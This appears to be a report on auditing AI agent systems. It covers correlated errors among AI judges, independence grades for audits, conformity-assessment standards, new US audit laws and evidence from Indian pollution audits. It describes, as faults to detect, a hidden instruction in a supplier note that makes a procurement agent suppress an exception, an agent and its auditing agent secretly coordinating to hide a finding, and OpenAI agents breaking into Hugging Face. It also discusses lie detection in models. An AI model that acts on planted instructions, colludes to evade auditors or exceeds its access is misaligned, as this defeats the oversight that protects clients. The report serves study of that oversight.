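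Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using leading models from different companies did almost nothing to make errors more independent on this test, since such pairs had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models.

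Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one gave a much lower correlation, only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models named above reached 93.3% by themselves. A panel with more independent judges can still make more mistakes if the extra judges are weak. An auditor looking for rare faults may do better to investigate every fault that any judge reports than to take a vote, if there are enough people to handle the false alarms.

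Using a different kind of system as the auditor may not make its errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compares ordinary language models with two specialised models for scoring text, and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors. The paper can't establish why. Both kinds might read the scoring rules too literally, for example, or the human raters might follow unwritten conventions.

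Engineers had this problem with redundant software long before AI. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. They borrow the beta factor from safety engineering, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In their model, a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault with probability $\gamma$, and each reviewer otherwise misses it independently with probability $q$. The chance that all $k$ reviewers miss it is

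$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, $\gamma$ is about 4.6%, so even a very large panel would miss more faults than two independent reviewers.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, found a weakness in this argument. Some faults may be harder to find than others, and a model based on difficulty fits the same figures for two reviewers without such a floor. It predicts that 0.94% of faults would be missed by all nine reviewers in a group of nine, compared with 4.64% in the original model. Nobody can tell from data on pairs of reviewers which model is right, and Ghanem and Al-Bander now call 4.6% an upper limit.

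### Three ways to audit a procurement agent

To compare kinds of audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a hypothetical agent that matches a company's invoices with its purchase orders and delivery receipts, and reports any exceptions. They consider four faults:

- a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress an exception
- a duplicate invoice has altered payment details
- an operator rewrites the log of exceptions
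- the agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to hide a finding

Under self-attestation, the agent writes a monthly report on its own controls. In the internal audit, a company team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs. In the external audit, an outside firm checks records produced by attested execution, using another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program that matches invoices.

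The chance that an audit reveals a fault is the probability that the auditor catches it multiplied by the probability that the auditor then reports it. If the evidence contains no usable trace of the fault, the chance is zero. The table shows the results for these audits and four variations.

| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
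|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External, separate technology | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| External, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal, separate technology | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
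| Grade 2 throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

The 5.9% is calculated from two values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, and none of the other percentages was measured either. They assume that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses share a cause with the agent's, which leaves a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The figure also leaves out whatever the human auditors would find themselves, so it is of little use for judging a real internal audit department.

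The zeros for the internal audit depend on a different assumption, that an auditor can't use a log the provider controls to detect rewriting or coordination between two agents. This is reasonable for rewriting if the log has no outside checkpoints, but less obvious for coordination, because careless agents might leave evidence even in an ordinary log.

The model also gives no credit for self-attestation, which may seem harsh. *Self-Correction Bench (2025)* offers some support for treating it as weak evidence, finding that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Its measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This also suggests that a second copy of a model could catch some of the first copy's errors if it reads them as another author's work.

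In the model, the company gains more by moving its internal team to technology separate from the agent's than by hiring outsiders who use the agent's own model family. The worst result across the four faults is 51.6% for the internal team and 8.9% for the outsiders. The gap depends on how well the separate technology finds faults that fixed rules can't settle. On a less favourable assumption, the internal team's worst result falls to 30.6%, and the worst result for an external audit with separate technology falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. Both still do much better than auditors who use the agent's model family.

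### Does the lowest grade govern?

The argument for the lowest-grade rule is that somebody who wants an undeserved clean report will attack the weakest part of the audit, and an average grade would hide that weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign a false report however good the logs are, and an honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion from altered logs.

But the scales are ordinal, so they rank audits without measuring the distance between them. A 2 for control and a 2 for evidence may not represent the same amount of protection, so the lowest grade may not mark the weakest part. The overall grade also depends on how each scale is divided into levels. Suppose one audit has grades 1, 2 and 2 for control, components and evidence, and another has 2, 1 and 2. Both get 1 overall, the lowest of their three grades. If the bottom control level were split into 0 for an agent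 that reviews itself and 1 for operators who review their own agent, every higher control grade would go up by one. The first audit would then have 2, 2 and 2 and get 2 overall, while the second would have 3, 1 and 2 and still get 1. The first would now rank above the second, although neither audit had changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection but reply that the rule is easy to read, shows which grade is weakest, and does better than averaging in their model. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the lowest grade overstated the protection against the worst fault in 26.6% of cases and understated it in 23.4%. The average overstated it in 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% but understated it in 34.4%. These comparisons assume the model's own percentages are correct, so they can't show that the rule works for real audits.

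Even within the model, audits with the same overall grade can have very different results. An internal team with separate technology and a regulator's auditor with only the provider's logs both get an overall grade of 1, but their worst results are 51.6% and 0%, respectively. The internal team also does better than an audit with 2 for all three grades, although 2 is the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. They now describe their minimum grades as placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. Srivastava avoids part of the problem by recording an evaluator's independence separately from how well a control works and not combining them into a score.

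The individual grades are still useful for deciding what to fix first. If an audit has grade 1 throughout, raising control or components to 3 does not improve the worst result, because two of the four faults still leave no trace the auditor can use. Raising evidence to 2 adds 17.4 percentage points to that result. The firm should therefore send signed checkpoints of its logs to an outsider before it pays for a more independent auditor. Grade 3 evidence adds nothing further for these four faults, but it would matter if the provider might write false records from the start.

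### What the auditor can see

An independent auditor can still have too little access, and may have to depend on the audited company for more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack, describes, for example, how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven specific questions. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for model access. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work.

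METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The control scale has no grade for an unpaid auditor who depends on a company's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recognises that financial rules can't remove this pressure, because an auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It adds that auditors may find it hard to stay below limits such as 10% or 15% of revenue from one client when there are so few companies to audit. (Evidence on how payment affects auditors' findings comes later in the report.)

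OpenAI's cooperation improved METR's evidence. The company invited the researchers back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved in the attack. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

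How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks while varying their access to the audited model, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. When the task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals. The auditor can estimate this difference by comparing the model's average outputs for each group, which it can see without internal access.

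In the next task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction made some detection possible, and access to the model's internal layers improved it further, plausibly because the layers nearest the input keep information about the query that the output no longer contains.

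The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. With access to only text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one internal layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. More data could partly make up for less access, but on average it didn't close the gap.

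These detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made the result worse. An auditor with full access and an excellent test score could therefore still have a poor detector for the lies the audit needs to catch. The experiments used small classifiers and benchmark transcripts, so they don't establish how much access a real audit requires.

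To check the firm's March claim, an auditor needs complete logs from the mail gateway and the authorization server, and has little use for the model's internal layers. If the firm claimed that its reading agent ignores hidden instructions, the auditor would have to run the agent on many documents and know how to write convincing attacks.

None of the three grades measures that skill. An auditor appointed by an insurer, with separate technology and attested records, could still test the gateway only with single attachments. The audit would then get the top grade but miss the fault that the firm's own reviewer found in April. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

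### AI systems as auditors

When the auditor is an AI agent, the same three questions apply to it. If it checks invoices that a model from its own family drafted, its components grade is 0. Its records also need protection, or nobody can confirm which invoices it read.

An AI auditor is most useful when a person can check its findings. If it reports that an email on 6 March had no grant, the reviewer can look up the email in the gateway's log and search for the grant, so it doesn't matter whether the auditor shares a model with the agent that sent the email. But if it reads 400 summaries and reports that none discloses confidential information, the reviewer has nothing specific to check, and the value of the report depends on how often the auditor and the firm's agents miss the same things. The firm can use an auditor from the same model family as its agents to look for problems, but it shouldn't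 treat a clean result as independent confirmation.

An AI auditor can also help when there is too much evidence for people to read in full. This was the case with the Hugging Face transcripts, so METR relied heavily on what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". A program with fixed rules is better for jobs it can do, such as matching deliveries with grants, because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

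In 2026, KPMG tested an AI audit without relying on it. According to The Irish Times, KPMG used more than 100 agents to review the accounts of an unnamed FTSE 250 company while its accountants carried out a normal audit, and it based its formal opinion only on the normal audit. KPMG, which hopes to sell the service, says the agents sometimes asked better questions and went deeper than the accountants. It also says a person had to step in once, when an agent failed to match regulations to the company's documents. The newspaper's report gives no count of the errors that either audit missed, so the trial can't show whether the agents and the accountants missed different things.

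Someone must also be accountable for the audit's conclusion. The Irish Times quotes Mark Babington of the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, as saying that the auditor remains accountable whatever technology a firm uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise let AI systems produce evidence at any grade, but they require that a named person sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

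They also propose an experiment that would replace their assumed values with measurements. Researchers would plant known faults in agents' work and have auditors with different degrees of shared technology look for them, including panels of three or more. The firm could do a small version. Suppose it plants 200 faults in copies of old records, and its existing checks and a new AI auditor each miss 20. If their misses were independent, they should have about two in common. If they have ten in common, the correlation is

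$$\rho = \frac{0.05 - 0.10^2}{0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.44$$

With so few misses, the estimate would be rough, and it would apply only to the kinds of faults the firm thought to plant.

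## Self-declaration, certification and independent audit: what each one asserts

A client who asks the document firm for proof that its agents are under control will probably receive a declaration, a certificate or an auditor's report rather than a set of independence grades. Any of the three might support the claim "our agent system conforms to standard X", but they can differ greatly in the work behind them and in who is accountable if the claim is false.

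### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), provides the standard vocabulary for such statements and classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first party provides the object being assessed, as the firm provides its agents, or is itself the object. A second party has an interest in using the object, as the clients do. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object.

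An audit is still a first-party one even if the firm hires a consultant to audit its agents, as long as the firm controls the consultant's work. Investors in the object being assessed and people who advertise it are also first parties. Regulators that protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users, although an auditor appointed by a regulator gets the top grade for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

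ISO/IEC also distinguishes between checking something and making a statement about it. An audit collects information about an object and evaluates how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. An attestation is a statement that the object meets them. A declaration is an attestation by a first party, and a certification is an attestation by a third party. An attestation by a customer has no special name. Accreditation is a statement about the certifier by the body that supervises it.

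An attestation is issued only after a positive result, so a client may see a certificate from a firm that passed on its third attempt and nothing from a firm that failed. An audit report can list the failures, which makes it more useful to the client if the firm is willing to share it.

The vocabulary also distinguishes between confirming claims about the past and confirming claims about the future. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, so it suits the claim about March's emails. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. If the firm promises that its agents will protect documents next year, that promise can be validated but not verified.

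ISO/IEC 17050, a companion standard from 2004, covers the supplier's declaration of conformity. The declaration should identify the issuer, the object and the requirements, state any limits on its validity, and carry a date and a signature. The issuer also keeps supporting documents. A line on a firm's website that reads "our agents conform to X", with no version or signature, falls well short of this.

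| Form and speaker | Object | Criteria | Evidence | Who answers if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the firm | Whatever the firm names, such as its three agents | A standard or policy that the firm chooses, unless a law sets one | The firm's own tests and records | The firm |
| Assessment by a client | The service that the client uses | The client's contract or questionnaire | Whatever the firm agrees to show | The firm for false answers, and the client for a careless check |
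| Certificate from an outside body | The product, process or system in the certificate's scope | A published standard | The certifier's audit or tests, often of the firm's records | The certifier for its work, and the firm for what it told the certifier |
| Report by an independent auditor | The claim or system, and the period, that the two sides agreed on | Criteria fixed before the audit | Records and tests that the auditor selects | The auditor for the conclusion, and the firm for the system |

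The last column is only a rough guide, because the answer depends on the contract and the country. ISO/IEC warns that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### One sentence from different speakers

Suppose standard X requires a person to approve every external email that an agent sends.

| Who says "it conforms to X", and about what | What the speaker is asserting | What remains open |
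|---|---|---|
| The model vendor, about its model | The model behaved as X requires in the vendor's tests | Whether the firm connected it to a gateway that enforces approval |
| The firm, about its three agents | The firm has checked them and accepts responsibility | Whether anyone else would agree |
| A client, after visiting the firm | The agents meet this client's needs | Whether they meet another client's |
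| A test laboratory, about one configuration | That configuration passed on the day of the test | Whether the firm still uses it |
| A certification body, about the firm's management | The firm has a working process for managing AI | Whether the gateway refuses an email without a grant |
| An auditor, about the emails sent in March | Every email in scope had an approval | What happened in April |

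Any one of these statements could be true while the others were false. The vendor's statement is the least useful to the firm's clients, because X is about approvals, which the model doesn't control.

"Independently audited" can be just as vague. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, lists what an audit of an AI system should cover, starting with whether the system suits its actual use and whether its processes, controls and performance are as claimed. That is enough for an audit that only checks a claim. A broader audit would also cover whether the system reduces risks sufficiently, where its data came from, and whether someone with enough authority from outside the project has reviewed it. A client needs to know which type the firm paid for.

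### A certified management system

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against, covers the company's management system. By issuing a certificate, the certifier asserts that the company has policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes for the activities in the certificate's scope. The certifier looks at examples of this work, which may not involve the document agents.

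The firm could have held a valid certificate throughout the months when its gateway compared only the first attachment with the grant. A good management system makes it more likely that somebody will find such a fault and be required to fix it. But the certifier doesn't have to send a test email with two attachments, so the certificate is not evidence that the gateway would have refused such an email.

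ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers, can make a certificate more reliable, but the certificate still covers only the management system. Designers of certification schemes make a basic distinction between management system certification and other forms of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's draft guide *Conformity assessment* (2025) has separate annexes for schemes that include management system certification, testing, inspection and declaration.

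"ISO certified" is also misleading because ISO doesn't certify anyone. Companies have to go to an outside body, according to ISO's public page *Conformity assessment*. A client should ask who that body was and who accredited it. The client should also ask for the scope of the certificate and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and explains any it left out.

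A client can ask the certifier whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is genuine, so Hillier is too harsh in saying that the standard "does not produce a verifiable artefact". The client can't, however, recheck the evidence behind the certificate. Hillier's own proposal also covers the governance of AI but not "the AI itself". At Documented, the lowest of its three levels, a company mostly has to show that it has written policies, an inventory and an accountable owner, so "AI Governance Verified" could mean little more than that the paperwork exists.

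### Internal control and notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, Article 43 requires the provider to follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.

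The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications can still choose internal control. Otherwise, it needs a notified body (an assessment organisation designated by a member state) to examine its quality system and technical documentation. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the law for that product, which often also involves a notified body.

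Article 47 requires a declaration of conformity in every case. The provider signs it, keeps it for ten years and takes responsibility for the system's compliance, so a notified body's certificate supplements the declaration but doesn't replace it. High-risk systems carry the CE mark whichever procedure applies. A notified body's identification number follows the mark only if that body took part, so the mark alone doesn't show that an outsider checked the system.

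The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the logging requirement. Once they apply, a provider that makes a substantial modification will have to repeat the assessment. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's obligations, so a provider that makes a false declaration risks a large fine if an authority discovers it.

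If the firm's document agents aren't high-risk, none of this applies to them, and the firm can't use the EU procedure to reassure its clients.

### SOC 2, STAR for AI and AIUC-1

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion and can include reservations, even though companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The company's management writes a description of the system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria, and the accountant reports on both. Management also decides which subjects the report covers beyond security. A report on security alone might not cover confidentiality, even if that is what the company's clients care about most.

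The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a programme called STAR for AI that includes both self-declaration and certification. At the lower level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about its controls. A higher level builds on outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001. If a vendor claims to be "in STAR for AI", the client should find out which level it holds before relying on the claim.

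AIUC-1 comes closest to the firm's case because it applies to an agent and the controls around it. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board illustrates how the standard would apply to an agent that might make an unauthorized refund. The evidence includes the settings that limit which tools the agent can use, limits on its transactions, and records of its tool calls. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions and reach restricted data. This is much closer to the firm's April review than a management system audit is.

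In the same illustration, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which counts only if someone has selected it. A firm might meet the standard without it. The clients were told that a person approves every external email, so they would have to check that the certificate covers this control.

AIUC suggests that an assurance record should identify the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, the open findings and the events that would require a new assessment. It should also give a current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. A client could use the same list to judge a self-declaration, a certificate or an audit report. Even when the record is very good, AIUC's scheme leaves it to the institution that uses the agent, rather than the assessor, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

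| Statement | Who makes it | What it is about | What the firm's clients still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration after internal control | The provider | One high-risk system | Whether an outsider would reach the same result |
| EU notified body's certificate | The notified body | The provider's quality system and the technical documentation | Whether last month's emails complied |
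| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | A management system | Whether anyone tested the gateway |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant | Controls that management has described | How the model behaves, and what carved-out suppliers do |
| STAR for AI self-assessment | The company | Its answers to a questionnaire | Whether the answers are true |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An outside body, after an audit | An agent and its controls | Whether the controls include human approval, unless the record lists them |

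None of the six would establish that every email in March had a grant, so the clients need someone to audit that claim.

### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

The firm's model vendor may soon face a different kind of check, an independent audit required by state law. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". Similar laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) require no audit. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text.

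Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". This is narrower than an audit of its models. The section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous year.

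The auditor therefore checks whether the developer does what its own framework says. A developer with a weak framework could pass, much as the document firm could weaken policy P-7 and then report full compliance with it. The Act limits this by listing ten subjects that the framework must address, including cybersecurity and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must also publish any material change and justify it within 30 days. An auditor could still write a favourable report without running the model.

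The Act requires audits of a developer's compliance, but it does not require outsiders to test the model. This helps explain why NPR reported in the autumn of 2026, nearly three months after Pritzker signed the Act, that no law requires outside evaluation of AI models. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no minimum amount of third-party assessment.

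The Illinois version is a fairly demanding compliance audit. The auditor needs people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may provide them only on its own premises and restrict note-taking. The signed report covers material deviations from the requirements, the developer's internal controls, and whether senior staff have real authority over those controls. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents often leave it unclear whether senior staff have this authority.

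The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The public will learn whether the developer "substantially complied", a term the Act doesn't define.

The rule on financial interests might be hard to apply. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR points out that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a partnership like this would disqualify an auditor. In ISO/IEC's terms, it would depend on whether Anthropic controls the evaluators' work.

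If the developer makes a materially false statement about its compliance, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. It has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report, although other laws might apply.

### California: approval of auditors

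California's SB 813 regulates auditors but does not require companies to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The first designations may have to wait for the agency's criteria.

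CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's laws.

A designation under the other law is a statement about an auditor's expertise, so it resembles accreditation more than certification. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a designated organisation to develop or use AI in California. A designation also doesn't mean that the state recommends or endorses any AI system, and the agency has to publish a prominent notice to that effect. If the firm advertised that a "state-designated" organisation had checked its agents, clients could easily think that California had approved the agents.

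An audit might still help the firm in court. Suppose its agent sends a client's documents to a stranger and the client sues. If an auditor had checked the agent under a standard identified through the law, the court could consider that audit, but the audit wouldn't settle the case. Failing to follow such a standard also doesn't by itself make the firm liable.

The designated organisations may charge market rates if their fees don't depend on the findings. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation, and must consider conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in the organisation's audit reports. A Californian auditor that signs a false report could therefore lose its designation, while the Illinois law penalises only the developer.

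### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord on AI safety, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

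All six companies signed the accord, but they were promising to do things later, so it isn't a declaration of conformity, which asserts that something already meets a requirement. Nobody has yet checked anything under the accord, and it sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

The word "or" in the pledge also leaves the companies a lot of freedom. An auditor might spend months on a company's procedures without testing a model, while an evaluator might test a model for a few days and never see the procedures. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release, but received only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

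The accord probably couldn't replace the audits in Illinois, because it is a voluntary pledge and doesn't require audits. The state lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### The case for self-declaration

The firm could reasonably ask why it needs an outsider, since it knows its own system best. Its engineers can read every log and remember the newsletter exemption, while an outsider sees only what the firm provides. NTIA accepts that a company's assessment benefits from this access. An outside evaluator with four days to test a model may well understand it less than the people who built it.

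Self-declaration is also faster than certification. If a system undergoes an average of one material change a month, as assumed earlier, there is only about a 5% chance that the tested configuration is still in place after a quarter. A certifier who visits once a year will usually be describing an old system, while the firm can repeat its tests and sign a new declaration on the day of a change. Self-declaration also saves the certifier's fee, which matters more to a small firm than to a large one. Requiring every firm to hire a certifier could push small firms out of the market without making their agents any safer.

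Some of the companies and trade groups that commented on NTIA's inquiry warned that they would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. They have an interest in keeping these assessments private, but a publication requirement would create that incentive. The firm's reviewer might have hesitated to record the attachment fault if every client would read about it the next day.

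Most of these arguments support careful self-assessment, which few people oppose, but they don't establish that outsiders should believe the result. The engineers who know the system best may share the assumption that caused the fault, and NTIA concluded that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. If evaluators have too little time or access, it is better to give them more than to leave them out. If the argument from candour is right, it is a reason to keep some internal reviews private, but the firm can't then use those reviews as public evidence.

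NTIA also reported in March 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. That was a fair reason to begin with self-assessment, but it is weaker now that evaluators have a shared standard for their working conditions and Illinois has set rules for auditors.

The strongest argument for self-declaration is legal. A firm that signs its own statement can't later blame a certifier for the contents, and it may owe damages to a client who relied on the statement. A firm that expects to pay for its mistakes has a good reason to check before signing. An outside certificate can weaken this incentive if managers come to see conformity as the certifier's job.

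But liability works only if somebody finds out that the declaration was false, and the clients never see the gateway's log. The penalty also has to be large enough, and in Illinois the maximum for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that the audit rule covers. The good-faith defence lets a company avoid the penalty for a false statement that it reasonably believed, which does nothing for the clients who relied on that statement.

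Making auditors liable for false assurance may also limit which claims they will sign. One group that responded to NTIA thought that auditors who could be liable should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. The claim about March's emails is nearly that simple, but "Our agents protect your confidential information" is much harder to reduce to a yes or no. A cautious auditor may refuse to sign it, and the firm's own declaration may then be the only statement on the subject that a client can get.

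## What happens when outsiders check the claims

The document firm's clients can't check most of its claims themselves, so they rely on an auditor. The best evidence on whether it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed this for some factories at random. For AI agents, the most detailed case is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It shows how much an outsider can learn about a system of many agents, and how much still depends on the company being investigated.

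### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report. No audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

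In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Before the experiment, plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Properly measuring the pollution at most plants cost more than that, so some auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

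The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
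- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The agency also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants for comparison. Under the ordinary rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Under the new rules, the rate fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

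Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under one set with its reports under the other. Auditors reported more truthfully when the plant couldn't dismiss them and someone might repeat their measurements. A client who looks only at an auditor's qualifications would therefore miss the conditions that made the reports more truthful.

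The plants also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The repeat visits may also have been a strong deterrent. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year. If each plant independently has a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsifies reports for all 15 has about a 96% chance of at least one visit.

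### When the audited company pays

The ordinary Gujarat audits are also evidence against relying on outside auditors. More than a quarter of them contained a false pass, despite certification, rotation and penalties. Certification and rotation may help, but they weren't enough while the plant was the auditor's customer.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found evidence of the same problem in credit rating, where companies pay agencies to rate their debt. One compared an agency paid by companies with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake. The other found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business. Both studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment.

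A 2002 US law authorized the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to decide who may audit public companies, and to investigate and fine auditors. The law didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the country's securities regulator supported such a rule. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

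### From factories to AI agents

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's control scale, the ordinary Gujarat audits would get a 2 and the audits under the new rules a 3. The accountants hired by the document firm are in the same position as the ordinary auditors. The experiment is a good reason to try having an insurer or regulator choose and pay the accountants instead. But it doesn't show how large the benefit would be, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

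The repeat visits worked because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain against a numerical limit. The claim about March's emails would be even easier to recheck, since another auditor could match the original deliveries and grants again. A claim that the reading agent ignores hidden instructions would be harder to recheck, because a different result could mean either that the first auditor cheated or that the agent behaved differently the second time.

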